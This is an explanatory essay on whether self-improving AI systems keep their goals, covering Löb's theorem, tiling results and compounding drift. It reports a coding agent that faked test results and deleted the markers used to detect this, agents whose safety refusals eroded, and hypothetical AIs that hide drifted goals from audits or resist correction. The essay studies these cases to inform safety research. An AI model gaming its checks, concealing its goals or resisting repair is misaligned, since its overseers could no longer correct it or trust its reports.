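The successors also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, no matter which heads come off first. From the standard axioms of arithmetic, we can prove this for any particular height of hydra, such as 3 or 300, but not for all heights at once. If we add the principle that those axioms lead only to true conclusions, we can prove the general result. So a successor that loses this principle can't prove a theorem its predecessor could, even if it is much faster.

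### Keeping the same strength

The 2013 draft has two constructions in which the successors don't get weaker. The first reverses the list. Each theory in an endless series U<sub>0</sub>, U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub>, … includes the principle that the next theory's proofs are right, but no theory directly includes this principle about its own proofs.

The simple form of this fails. Adding 1 to every index in a U<sub>0</sub> proof gives a U<sub>1</sub> proof. U<sub>0</sub> can prove this, so it can prove that U<sub>1</sub> proves whatever U<sub>0</sub> proves about ordinary arithmetic. Since U<sub>0</sub> trusts U<sub>1</sub>, it also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove anything.

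Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. Logicians can assign a number to every possible proof. In the repaired series, U<sub>n</sub> trusts U<sub>n+1</sub> only if n is not the number of a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. Assuming that set theory is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and a simple calculation confirms it for any particular n. But U<sub>0</sub> can't prove that it holds for every n at once, so it can no longer shift all its proofs up by one.

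An AI built this way could approve its successors indefinitely, but it would hold a false belief about the foundations of mathematics. U<sub>0</sub> can prove that if the condition always held, U<sub>0</sub> would be inconsistent. It therefore also proves that the condition fails somewhere, which would mean that set theory contains a contradiction.

The second construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number κ to the theory. If κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1. So if B proves that an action is safe for κ steps, A can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps.

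Someone reasoning from outside the theory can show by induction that it can be true for any κ. If κ is 0, the new principle has no effect, so it can't introduce an error. If the theory is true when κ is n, it is also true when κ is n + 1. The agent's trust can therefore last for any number of steps, but the agent never learns how large κ is. It also isn't clear what κ would stand for in the world, or what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory like this. The draft offers both constructions as evidence that the obstacle isn't absolute, not as designs for a real AI.

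### Changing the logic

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver instead adds to arithmetic the notion of a statement being assertible, without assuming that every statement either is assertible or isn't. His system can't prove that nobody could assert "This sentence is not assertible," only that anyone who could would also be able to assert a contradiction. He argues that if such a system is right about arithmetic, it effectively verifies its own soundness. However, an agent using it has to be willing to act when it is assertible that an action is safe, which is weaker than knowing that the action is safe.

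Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks at logics of belief, in which □φ means that the agent believes φ. He shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. Roughly, a logic that keeps □φ → φ for every statement can stay consistent only by dropping something else used in the nine steps of Löb's proof. It could do without sentences like L, but then the agent would be less able to reason about itself. Or it could drop step 4, so that the agent might believe something without believing that it believes it.

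### The procrastination paradox

An agent that did manage to trust its successors completely could still fail at a very easy task. Suppose an AI has to press a button at least once, on any day. Each day's version can press the button or leave it to the next day's version. Every version follows the rule of leaving the button only after proving that a later version will press it.

Today's version reasons as follows:

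1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it.
2. If it leaves the button, it will have proved that some later version will press it.
3. Its proofs are right, so some later version will press it.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed after today, so leaving it is fine.

Every version can reason like this, so no version ever presses the button. Each version follows the rule and relies on a proof, but the proof's conclusion is false.

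*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* discusses this paradox together with the Löbian obstacle. In its formal model, simple approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. An agent needs to trust a successor enough to build it, but not so much that it can keep passing the task on indefinitely.

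The chain of weaker theories avoids the paradox because it eventually ends. If the first version uses T<sub>3</sub>, it can leave the button to a version that uses T<sub>2</sub>, and so on, but the version that uses T can't rely on another version's proofs and has to press the button itself. The weakening is a serious drawback in a long series of improvements, but here it prevents the versions from putting off the button press forever.

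### From proof to probability

An AI could start a successor that is very probably safe without proving that it is safe, just as most people would appoint a surgeon without proof that she will never make a mistake. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. However, Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

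An agent first needs a way to assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning, which ordinary probability theory doesn't provide. One early solution used "reflective oracles," imaginary devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. In *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski objects that this doesn't solve the problem of Vingean reflection. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but no real computer can look ahead like this.

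Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is more realistic. The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is fixed, but since you can't calculate it, 10% is a sensible probability that it's a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that you know all the logical consequences of what you believe.

Logical induction works like a betting market on mathematical statements. Simple programs buy and sell bets, and the prices serve as the AI's probabilities. The prices can be imperfect, but no reasonably simple betting strategy can keep making money from them. They also become reliable for many statements about the prices themselves, which an agent needs to reason about its own future judgement.

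Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, in which market prices serve as the agent's probabilities. One difficulty is that the early prices can be almost anything, because the AI hasn't had time to think. This is a particular problem for the agents that Demski and colleagues study, which are supposed to act on their initial probabilities.

A reply to a question about the plan, apparently by Demski, says that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks proving that a whole system is safe is more promising than having the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He also thinks this work matters even if nobody intends to let an AI modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are effectively fighting it and have to make sure it never gets the chance.

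### The 2025 tiling theorem

Demski and colleagues work with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying is a pure loss. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

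0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45,

so the updateless agent pays.

The example matters for self-modification because, before the toss, an agent that expected to refuse would have a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent doesn't have this reason, since it already follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

The first theorem in *Understanding Trust* is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation. If the agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself, because a plan without rewriting can produce the same behaviour. But this agent doesn't need to trust its later self, since it has already made every decision.

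A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, which can leave it worse off. Suppose you ask an agent to choose a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability p, red is worth $5 × p and green is worth $10 × (1 − p). It will choose red whenever p is above two thirds, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10. An agent that expected to choose this way would want to rewrite itself.

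The main theorem, which later work cites as Theorem 3 of "DHR25" (from the authors' initials and the year), says that under certain assumptions an agent that makes one decision at a time still never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every self-modifying action m,

E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a),

where u is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, and the maximum is over all actions a that don't modify the agent. The theorem has five assumptions:

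- **Limited Self-Modification:** a rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and that response isn't another rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewriting itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so when it would already respond in that way.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent considers the best pair of responses, one for now and one for the other situation. It expects to do at least as well if its later response is "whatever belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew what that response was.
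- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it always chooses the response with the highest expected utility, although it may not know which response that is.

The proof compares a rewrite with a series of alternatives, each worth at least as much as the one before. Suppose the hospital system could rewrite itself on Monday so that it will always open a second ward when flu season starts. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself on Monday and opening the ward anyway. That can't be worth more than the best pair of a Monday action and a response to flu season. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the system loses nothing if it describes the response only as "whatever belongs to the best pair". By Action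 Coordination, this is the response it would judge best when flu season starts. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it will choose that response without any rewrite. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday.

The system doesn't have to predict what it will do in flu season, so this is a case of Vingean reflection. But Demski and colleagues recognise that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and their results mathematical sketches.

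Applying the theorem to a seed AI leaves another gap, because the theorem shows that an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas a seed AI's job is to build something better. A successor with faster hardware, new concepts and a different way of making decisions can't be described as the same agent with one response changed.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned 2026 note that doesn't appear to be peer-reviewed, tries to weaken the third assumption. It shows that if the agent can misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error. It then argues that if the agent learns from repeated experience, its average error approaches zero.

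A low average error can be misleading when a single mistake is permanent. If an agent made a large error in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, only seven of its first million rounds would be bad, and its average error would still approach zero. But if it rewrote itself badly in one of those seven rounds, it might not be the same agent in later rounds.

The note's guarantee of the best overall result depends on a further assumption. Either the agent's choice in one situation must be independent of its choice in the other, or the agent must keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. Under either assumption, a rewrite can still change only one response, and the agent and its successor must use the same probabilities. The note doesn't settle what happens when the successor forms its own probabilities, as a target AI with a new design almost certainly would.

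### The goal that a proof preserves

None of these proofs depends on the agent's goal. In *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine's goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function". In the 2025 theorem, u could stand for healthy patients or for paperclips, and the proof would still be valid. As with CompCert, a mathematician can therefore check that the builder passes its goal on correctly without taking a view on ethics.

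If each successor came with a proof that it had the same goal as its predecessor, even the thousandth version would have the first version's goal. People would then need to judge that goal only once, at the beginning, when the system was probably at its simplest.

But a Gödel machine would preserve a mistake in its original goal just as reliably. If its goal were to have few recorded deaths per admission, it would make any rewrite that it could prove would help it turn away the sickest patients.

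The mistake may also become harder to correct. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine will rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that this is useful "according to the present utility function". The paper also proves that one idealised agent will never modify itself if it changes only for a strict improvement, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it discounts future rewards at a constant rate. If the hospital's developers noticed after 500 versions that they should have asked for something other than few recorded deaths, the machine would have no reason to accept their correction. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems can eventually help with this too, by showing when an AI would trust people enough to let them change it or shut it down.

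They think that when people can justifiably trust an AI may be an even more important question than when one AI can trust another. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski writes that researchers could fully solve tiling under logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust an AI. Work on tiling mainly concerns AIs whose values are fully fixed, while people are often unsure what they value. He wants to extend the theory to agents that serve people with uncertain or conflicting values.

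Another extension would cover agents that describe the world in different terms. In *coherent care*, Demski says that this seems important for trust between people and AIs. It also matters for a chain of successors. The first hospital system might have a goal about patients, while a much later version might model the hospital only as cells and chemical reactions. Somebody would then have to decide which collections of cells count as patients, and whether a body on a ventilator with no brain activity still counts. A proof that the utility function hasn't changed wouldn't settle this, because the old function doesn't mention cells.

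## Do small errors grow over many rounds of self-improvement?

An AI that relies on probability instead of proof will sometimes accept a small risk. Yudkowsky pointed out that a self-improving AI might take the same small risk a billion times.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each change has a chance p of altering the AI's goal, however the earlier changes went. The chance that the goal is still intact after n changes is

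(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>,

where e is about 2.718. However small p is, the goal will almost certainly have changed at some point if n is large enough.

| Risk per change | Number of changes | Chance that the goal is intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% |

*What I Think, If Not Why* calls for a guarantee that would hold through a billion consecutive changes. To keep the total risk at 1% over that many changes, the risk of each one has to be about one in a hundred billion.

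Testing can't establish a figure this low. If n changes in a row have gone well and we know nothing else, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. Developers would therefore have to watch 300 billion successful changes, 300 times as many as the AI was going to make.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of designs that seemed to have, say, a 40% chance of staying safe, because if their errors compound, the real chance is close to zero. He doubted that anyone content with 40% would study the problem closely enough to discover this.

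### Replacing a billion risks with one

Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to prove each change safe with near certainty, much as engineers prove that a computer chip is correct. In the mid-2000s, chip verification needed both human ingenuity and computer algorithms. He hoped that an AI could combine the two when it rewrote its own code. It would also have the advantage of working inside a chip, where the same instruction nearly always has the same result. The guarantee would cover the criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, but not their effects on the world.

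Proofs can be wrong too. A cryptography research assistant on LessWrong remembered a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. But relying on proofs changes how the risks are related. If the proof checker is sound, it is sound for all billion changes, and if it has a bug, the bug was there from the start. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker or its assumptions are wrong. The risk for the whole series is then about 1%, whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. (Random hardware faults would still add up, so the machine would have to catch those in some other way.)

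### Is the risk really the same each time?

The argument assumes that p stays the same, or at least doesn't fall quickly. If each version is better than the last at checking its successor, p might halve every time. Starting from 1%, the total risk would then be at most

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

even over infinitely many changes. On the other hand, each successor may also be more complicated and therefore harder to check.

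Yudkowsky expected the risk to end eventually. In the case he considered most likely, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Its values freeze once it is smart enough to guarantee its own improvements. If this is right, drift is a danger only in the early rounds, but the AI permanently keeps whatever values it has at the end of them.

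There may also be far fewer than a billion risky changes, since improvements such as a faster way of sorting a list have little to do with an AI's goal. If we count only whole generations of trained models, a 1% risk of losing the goal in each of ten generations leaves about a 90% chance that it is intact. But the number of risky changes depends on what we count as a change, since a single training run adjusts the numbers in a network many thousands of times.

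In another discussion on LessWrong, a defender of the proof-based approach imagined copying a person's brain into a computer. The copy tries to reach superintelligence through billions of small changes to itself, using careful but ordinary human reasoning to decide which ones are safe. The defender expected it either to end up with very different values or to realise that it couldn't be confident enough, and stop. A critic replied that an AI can choose its own changes, so it can stick to those that are easy to check. This seems right for most routine improvements, but the changes that would make the AI much smarter are probably the hardest to check.

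Correlated errors can also be worse than independent ones. Suppose each of 200 training steps moves a model's values by one unit. If the directions are random, many steps cancel out, and the model typically ends up about 14 units (the square root of 200) from where it started. If something in the training pushes every step in the same direction, the model ends up 200 units away.

### Errors that get repaired

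The argument so far assumes that a changed goal stays changed. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is more hopeful, because its programmers need only a satisfactory first dynamic, which can then work out what should replace it. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to keep searching for its own errors. He wrote that if people scream, the rules change, and if they would predictably scream later, the rules change now.

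The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He thinks corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts close to it will move closer, as a marble near the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push. A roughly corrigible AI will want its developers to find its remaining flaws, including any in its corrigibility, so it will help them make it more corrigible.

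A simple model shows how much difference repair could make. Suppose that a sound system has a 1% chance of drifting in each round, and a drifted one has a 20% chance of repair. If x is the chance that the system is in a drifted state, then after the next round it is

0.8x + 0.01(1 − x).

This settles where drift and repair balance, at

x = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 5%.

With repair, the chance that the goal is corrupted is about 4% after ten rounds and about 5% after a thousand. Without repair, the goal would almost certainly be corrupted after a thousand rounds. Repair doesn't have to be very reliable, since a 10% chance of repair per round would still keep the chance of corruption at about 9%.

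### A drifted system has to allow the repair

The model's 20% chance of repair may be much too high, because it is based on the assumption that a drifted system is as easy to repair as a broken pump. A hospital system that has come to want computing hardware has a reason to hide this goal in every audit, since its developers would remove the goal if they found it.

Now suppose that one drift in ten makes the system resist repair permanently, while the other nine are as repairable as before. The risk is only 0.1% per round, but nothing reverses the resistance once it appears. After a thousand rounds, there is about a 62% chance that nobody can repair the system any more, and with enough rounds this becomes almost certain.

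Small errors in the AI's corrigibility may correct themselves while it stays inside what Christiano calls the basin, but a large enough error takes it outside, and it then has no reason to return. As with a Gödel machine, any safeguard against goal drift also preserves a goal that has already drifted.

Yudkowsky recalled that this was one of the first problems he noticed once he asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake. He therefore looked for a goal that people could keep correcting while the AI rewrote itself.

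Developers can easily overlook the second requirement. For example, they might add a rule that suspends the AI as soon as it starts looking for ways to deceive them. The AI has a reason to leave this rule out of its next version unless it considers suspension better than carrying on in those circumstances. Yudkowsky called this a hard open problem. He also thought developers should abandon their whole approach if such a rule were triggered, but he expected careless ones to fix the immediate fault and announce that the AI was back on track.

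Some mistakes are hard to undo even if the AI cooperates. If the first dynamic requires people to compromise on every change to the rules, they would have to compromise even to remove that requirement, so it would very probably stay. Yudkowsky therefore didn't want the first dynamic to begin with any one-way steps already taken.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Agents that rewrite parts of themselves now exist, so researchers can look for drift and repair in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's idea of an AI that edits its own code, but replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one simple coding agent, consisting of a language model (a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a program that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system did the following:

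1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its code.
3. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and put it in the archive if it could still edit code.

The run took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also helped when the agents used other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

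This experiment gives good evidence that errors can both compound and be repaired, at least for competence. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each new agent had to build on the latest one. A single bad change then made every later improvement harder. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a secondary analysis of the published results, lists a final score of only 23% for this version. With the archive, the system could go back to an earlier agent, or keep working on a weak one until it improved. The best agent's line of descent includes two temporary drops in score.

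The system could recover from these mistakes because they lowered the score. A change that altered an agent's goal without affecting its score would have stayed in the archive unnoticed. In 2004, Yudkowsky listed self-modification without a fixed target among the ways to wipe out humanity, giving directed evolution as an example. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that if the tests don't capture everything people want, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran their agents in an isolated environment and found no harmful behaviour, but goals had little opportunity to drift because the language model itself never changed.

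### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues found an agent that sometimes faked its tests in very long conversations. The language model wrote out a made-up command and made-up test results, then reported that all the tests had passed. The researchers ran the system again to see whether it could fix this fault.

To detect the fault, they had the program put special markers in its records whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating tool use, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2.

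Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, such as deleting tool results that the model had invented. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but the model could still invent test results. Against its instructions, the agent had removed the markers that the check relied on. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when the code was visible.

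Choosing agents by score can make such errors much more common than they would be by chance. Suppose one proposed change in 200 exploits a flaw in the check and always passes, while only one in ten of the others improves the score enough to pass. Out of 200 proposals, about 20 of the other changes will pass along with the exploit, so its share rises from 0.5% of proposed changes to almost 5% of accepted ones. If high-scoring agents also have more offspring, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the exploit is likely to spread.

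The important change in this case was only a few lines of code, so people could read it and see what had happened. They probably couldn't do that if a seed AI made a similar change to a neural network's weights.

### Safety lost along the way

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents became less safe as they improved themselves by retraining their own models, collecting memories, making new tools or reorganising how they worked.

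One agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model for programming, to work through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. Another system began with a single step, generating an answer, and spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise its work on programming problems. The researchers asked both systems to write harmful code before and after these rounds. They then tried to repair the damage with an extra instruction.

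| What the agent improved | Refusals before | Refusals after | After attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its way of working | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first repair was an instruction for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The second was an instruction for the system to pay attention to safety when combining several answers. Each recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost.

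The reorganised system produced three separate answers and chose the best. It tended to choose detailed answers, and for a request to write harmful software, the more detailed answer was also the more dangerous one. The system looked harmless, and an assessor who examined each step separately might easily have missed this problem.

The researchers also found that when models trained themselves on programming tasks they had invented, their safety fell gradually over 200 steps, as if most steps pushed in the same direction. This happened even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

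A customer service agent changed much more suddenly. It learned from its past conversations and customers' ratings, and its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A small, constant risk per round would describe this agent poorly, because a particular event caused the change.

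In a related test, Shao and colleagues gave models past experiences from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One medical agent had learned to reassure patients and suggest deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to somebody who had been shot. Leading models chose what had worked before over what the person needed in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the past experiences.

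These results don't show that a model acquired a new goal. A model that refuses fewer requests may only have lost a habit, and in the experiments with memories and reorganised work, the model's weights didn't change. But a hospital would use the whole system, and it would matter little to a patient whether bad advice came from the network or its notes.

### Why a rising score says little about goals

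Most studies of self-improving agents report as their main result a score that rises as the system changes. This score can be misleading even as a measure of competence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a system that tries 99 changes, none of which makes it better or worse. Each test score includes some random error, and the system keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. On average, it will keep about four useless changes. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the reported score will rise by about 7.5 points on average.

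A new test whose tasks played no part in choosing the changes would, on average, show no gain. Chen and colleagues offer this as a reference point, since the errors in real systems are often related. They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 60% reported a test of this kind and only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs. An AI did the first round of classification. In a random sample that people classified and checked, the figures were 45% and 14%.

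New tasks don't help if the new grader makes the same mistakes as the old one. Suppose a language model grades each version of the hospital system and gives higher scores to long, confident reports, so every change the system keeps adds one undeserved point. If the new grader has half that bias, the gain it measures will be ten points too high after 20 changes. If the system can also modify its own grader, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale.

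Even an accurate score measures only how well an agent does the tasks in the test, and it may not show how good the agent is at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. The scores that guided two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, correlated only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term improvement.

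They therefore judged each agent by its whole family:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted.

Suppose one agent solves 30 out of 60 tasks, and each of its three descendants solves 12. Another agent solves only 24, but each of its three descendants solves 33. The first agent scores higher, but together with its descendants it has a success rate of only 27.5%, compared with 51% for the second agent and its descendants. This combined success rate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term improvement on the two benchmarks. The new system reached almost 57% on SWE-bench Verified with less than half the computing time.

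A family score is a better guide to future competence, but it contains no information about goals. The theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine assumes that only the final agent's score matters, and that the expected result of a test doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it. A hospital system that treats patients well for a year and then diverts the budget would violate the second assumption, but its score and its family's score could both rise in every round of that year.

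To find out whether a goal has persisted, developers have to test for it separately, as Shao and colleagues did with refusals. The system shouldn't be able to change these tests or use them to choose its next version. Developers will also notice a gradual decline much earlier if they compare each version with the first one, rather than only with the one before it. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests at first, and the rate falls by one percentage point in every round. With 100 test requests, chance alone can easily change the result by a point or two, so each version will look about as safe as the previous one. After 45 rounds, though, the agent will refuse only 54% of harmful requests.

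## Would an aligned AI align its successor without further help?

An AI that shares its developers' goals has its own reason to watch for drift in those goals. If the first hospital system shares the town's goals, it will aim for the next system to share them too, because a successor with other goals would undo its work. An AI that can design its successor may well be able to get the successor's goals right too. People would then have to assess only the first system.

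Paul Christiano had made this argument by late 2014, in a post now on Arbital as *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then studying how an agent could keep its goal while rewriting itself, which led it to the Löbian obstacle. Christiano thought a human-level AI would treat rewriting itself as one more decision under uncertainty, so people could probably wait until they had such an AI and leave the problem to it.

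### The argument step by step

Christiano calls the present AI A and a possible successor B. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. A has the same preferences as we do. Call the utility function that represents them U.
2. A is as good as we are at estimating any quantity, whether it concerns the world or mathematics.
3. How good the future will be if B exists is one of these quantities, the expected value of U given that B exists.
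4. A therefore judges B as well as we could, and isn't predictably too hopeful or too gloomy about it.

To put invented numbers on this, let the present hospital system be worth 100 units a year to the town. A successor would be worth 130 if it shared the system's goal and −5,000 if it didn't. If A thinks there is a 2% chance that the goal would be wrong, building the successor is worth

0.98 × 130 − 0.02 × 5,000 ≈ 27,

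so A keeps things as they are. It would build the successor only if it could get the risk below about 0.6%.

A doesn't have to prove that B's reasoning is sound, or even trust its own reasoning completely. Christiano points out that people don't completely trust themselves either. They rely on their own judgement as far as experience has shown it to be good, much as they rely on a wise colleague's.

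Step 1 requires more than fidelity, because A has to share people's values and so must already be friendly. Step 2 requires competence. The argument therefore lets people make both judgements about A and skip B, rather than assess the builder and the product separately.

The conclusion also implies only that A decides about B as well as people would, and people might decide badly. If everyone, including A, puts the risk at 0.1% when it is really 2%, A will value the successor at about 125 and build it.

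### Tens of changes instead of billions

Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes. Christiano thinks this figure is misleading, because once AI does most of the design work, a few large improvements are enough to make the original system obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply its efficiency by

1.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 13.8.

By then the AI can redo the safety work far better than the people or the AI that started it. It also loses little by holding back small changes until together they would make it 30% faster. Just before each release, the old version works at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had, so waiting never slows it by as much as a quarter.

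To keep the total risk at 1% over 20 changes, each change would need a risk of about one in 2,000, instead of one in a hundred billion. Testing could conceivably establish a risk of one in 2,000.

Christiano also expects dangerous errors to be rare. Most bugs don't leave a program working almost exactly as intended while slightly changing what it is trying to achieve and giving it a reason to hide the change. Old versions can also monitor new ones as they work, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervisory systems fail at once.

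He adds that in AI design there is usually no adversary looking for unlikely ways to make the software fail. This argument is less convincing for systems that improve by trial and selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a coding agent deleted the markers that would have exposed its invented test results. Nobody wanted it to do this, but selecting agents by score had much the same effect as an adversary searching for a flaw in the check.

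### The competence gap

The comments under Christiano's post contain the main objection. The first comment is almost certainly by Daniel Dewey. It credits the term "competence gap" to Bostrom. According to Issawiki's *Competence gap*, Dewey did the same and seems to have been the first to use the term online.

Dewey imagined an AI that specialises in mathematics and computer science. It designs better AIs than people can, or changes too quickly for people to help, before it becomes a human-level reasoner in Christiano's sense. During this competence gap, the AI can improve itself but may not balance the risks as its developers would like. If the developers had already solved the problem of stable goals, they could give the AI the solution. Dewey also thought 30% was a large gain for a single software change in machine learning, though he wasn't sure how much this affected the argument.

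The next commenter is probably Yudkowsky, since someone replying later in the exchange contrasts their own position with "Eliezer's". The commenter called the gap the main issue. If an AI became as smart as all the mathematicians who might work on the problem, and did so without improving itself, people would gain nothing by doing the work in advance. But the commenter expected the gap to be much larger than that.

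Christiano replied that the relevant gap is between designing powerful AI and designing powerful AI that does what its designer wants. He didn't think the second was extremely hard, especially for a system that was itself a successful example. He accepted that a gap was plausible, because an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven. But he thought it would be surprising if an AI knew which designs were effective without understanding why it was effective itself, since the new designs would rest on the same ideas. For the gap to be a worry, the AI would have to understand why it was so capable but not why it wanted the right things, even though it wanted to find out and had people to explain it.

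This is a good answer for an AI that people designed by hand, but not for a trained neural network. Developers know many ways to make a network more capable, such as giving it more data or training it for longer, but they can't read its goals from its weights. A model could learn everything its developers know about building models and still be unable to do this.

Alignment can also fail after it has worked on earlier AIs. Issawiki describes a team that has aligned AIs with an IQ of 80, so to speak, but finds that the ones it trains next, with an IQ of 81, are misaligned. Neither the people nor the older AIs can work out how to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

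### Could people know that the first system was good enough?

In the last reply of the exchange, Benya Fallenstein, who researched the Löbian obstacle, traces the disagreement to whether people can get a first system that is both powerful enough and known to share their goals. Fallenstein explains this at length in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014).

Christiano's post persuaded Fallenstein that the best plan might be to build an AI as good as people at mathematical philosophy and have it improve itself ten or twenty times. The resulting AI would be between 13 and 190 times as capable as the first, and could then invent a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for much faster improvement. Each version would keep running and check its successor's reasoning for mistakes and signs of deception. If it found any, it could shut the successor down and fix the fault.

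Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of working, but only if the AI also had a clean design that its makers understood. Otherwise an old version couldn't be sure that no part of the new one was working towards deception. Today's models don't meet this condition, so having them supervise one another gives much less assurance than it would in Fallenstein's plan.

People would still need good reason to believe that the first AI was pursuing the goals they had given it, and that it would reason well about problems unlike any they had tested it on. As Fallenstein reports the conversation, Yudkowsky worried mainly about the goals and was fairly relaxed about the reasoning, at least at first. If an AI proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful over the following month, he expected its eventual superintelligent successor to keep the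 AI's goals, whether or not these were ours.

Fallenstein thought the theorems would leave important kinds of reasoning untested. For example, an AI may replace its whole description of the world, as when a hospital system that cared about patients starts to model only cells, or it may have to stop treating its own mind as separate from the physical world. These examples apparently changed Yudkowsky's view considerably. An AI might also have bad philosophical ideas that occur too rarely to appear in testing, or that it would reach only after hearing a smarter successor's arguments.

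Fallenstein considered the objection that a brilliant human might fail in the same strange situations, and answered that natural selection is much better than engineers at making robust things. Animals can live in cities, and trees can survive with holes in their trunks. People's ability to cope with new problems may also come from natural selection, in which case an equally intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily have it.

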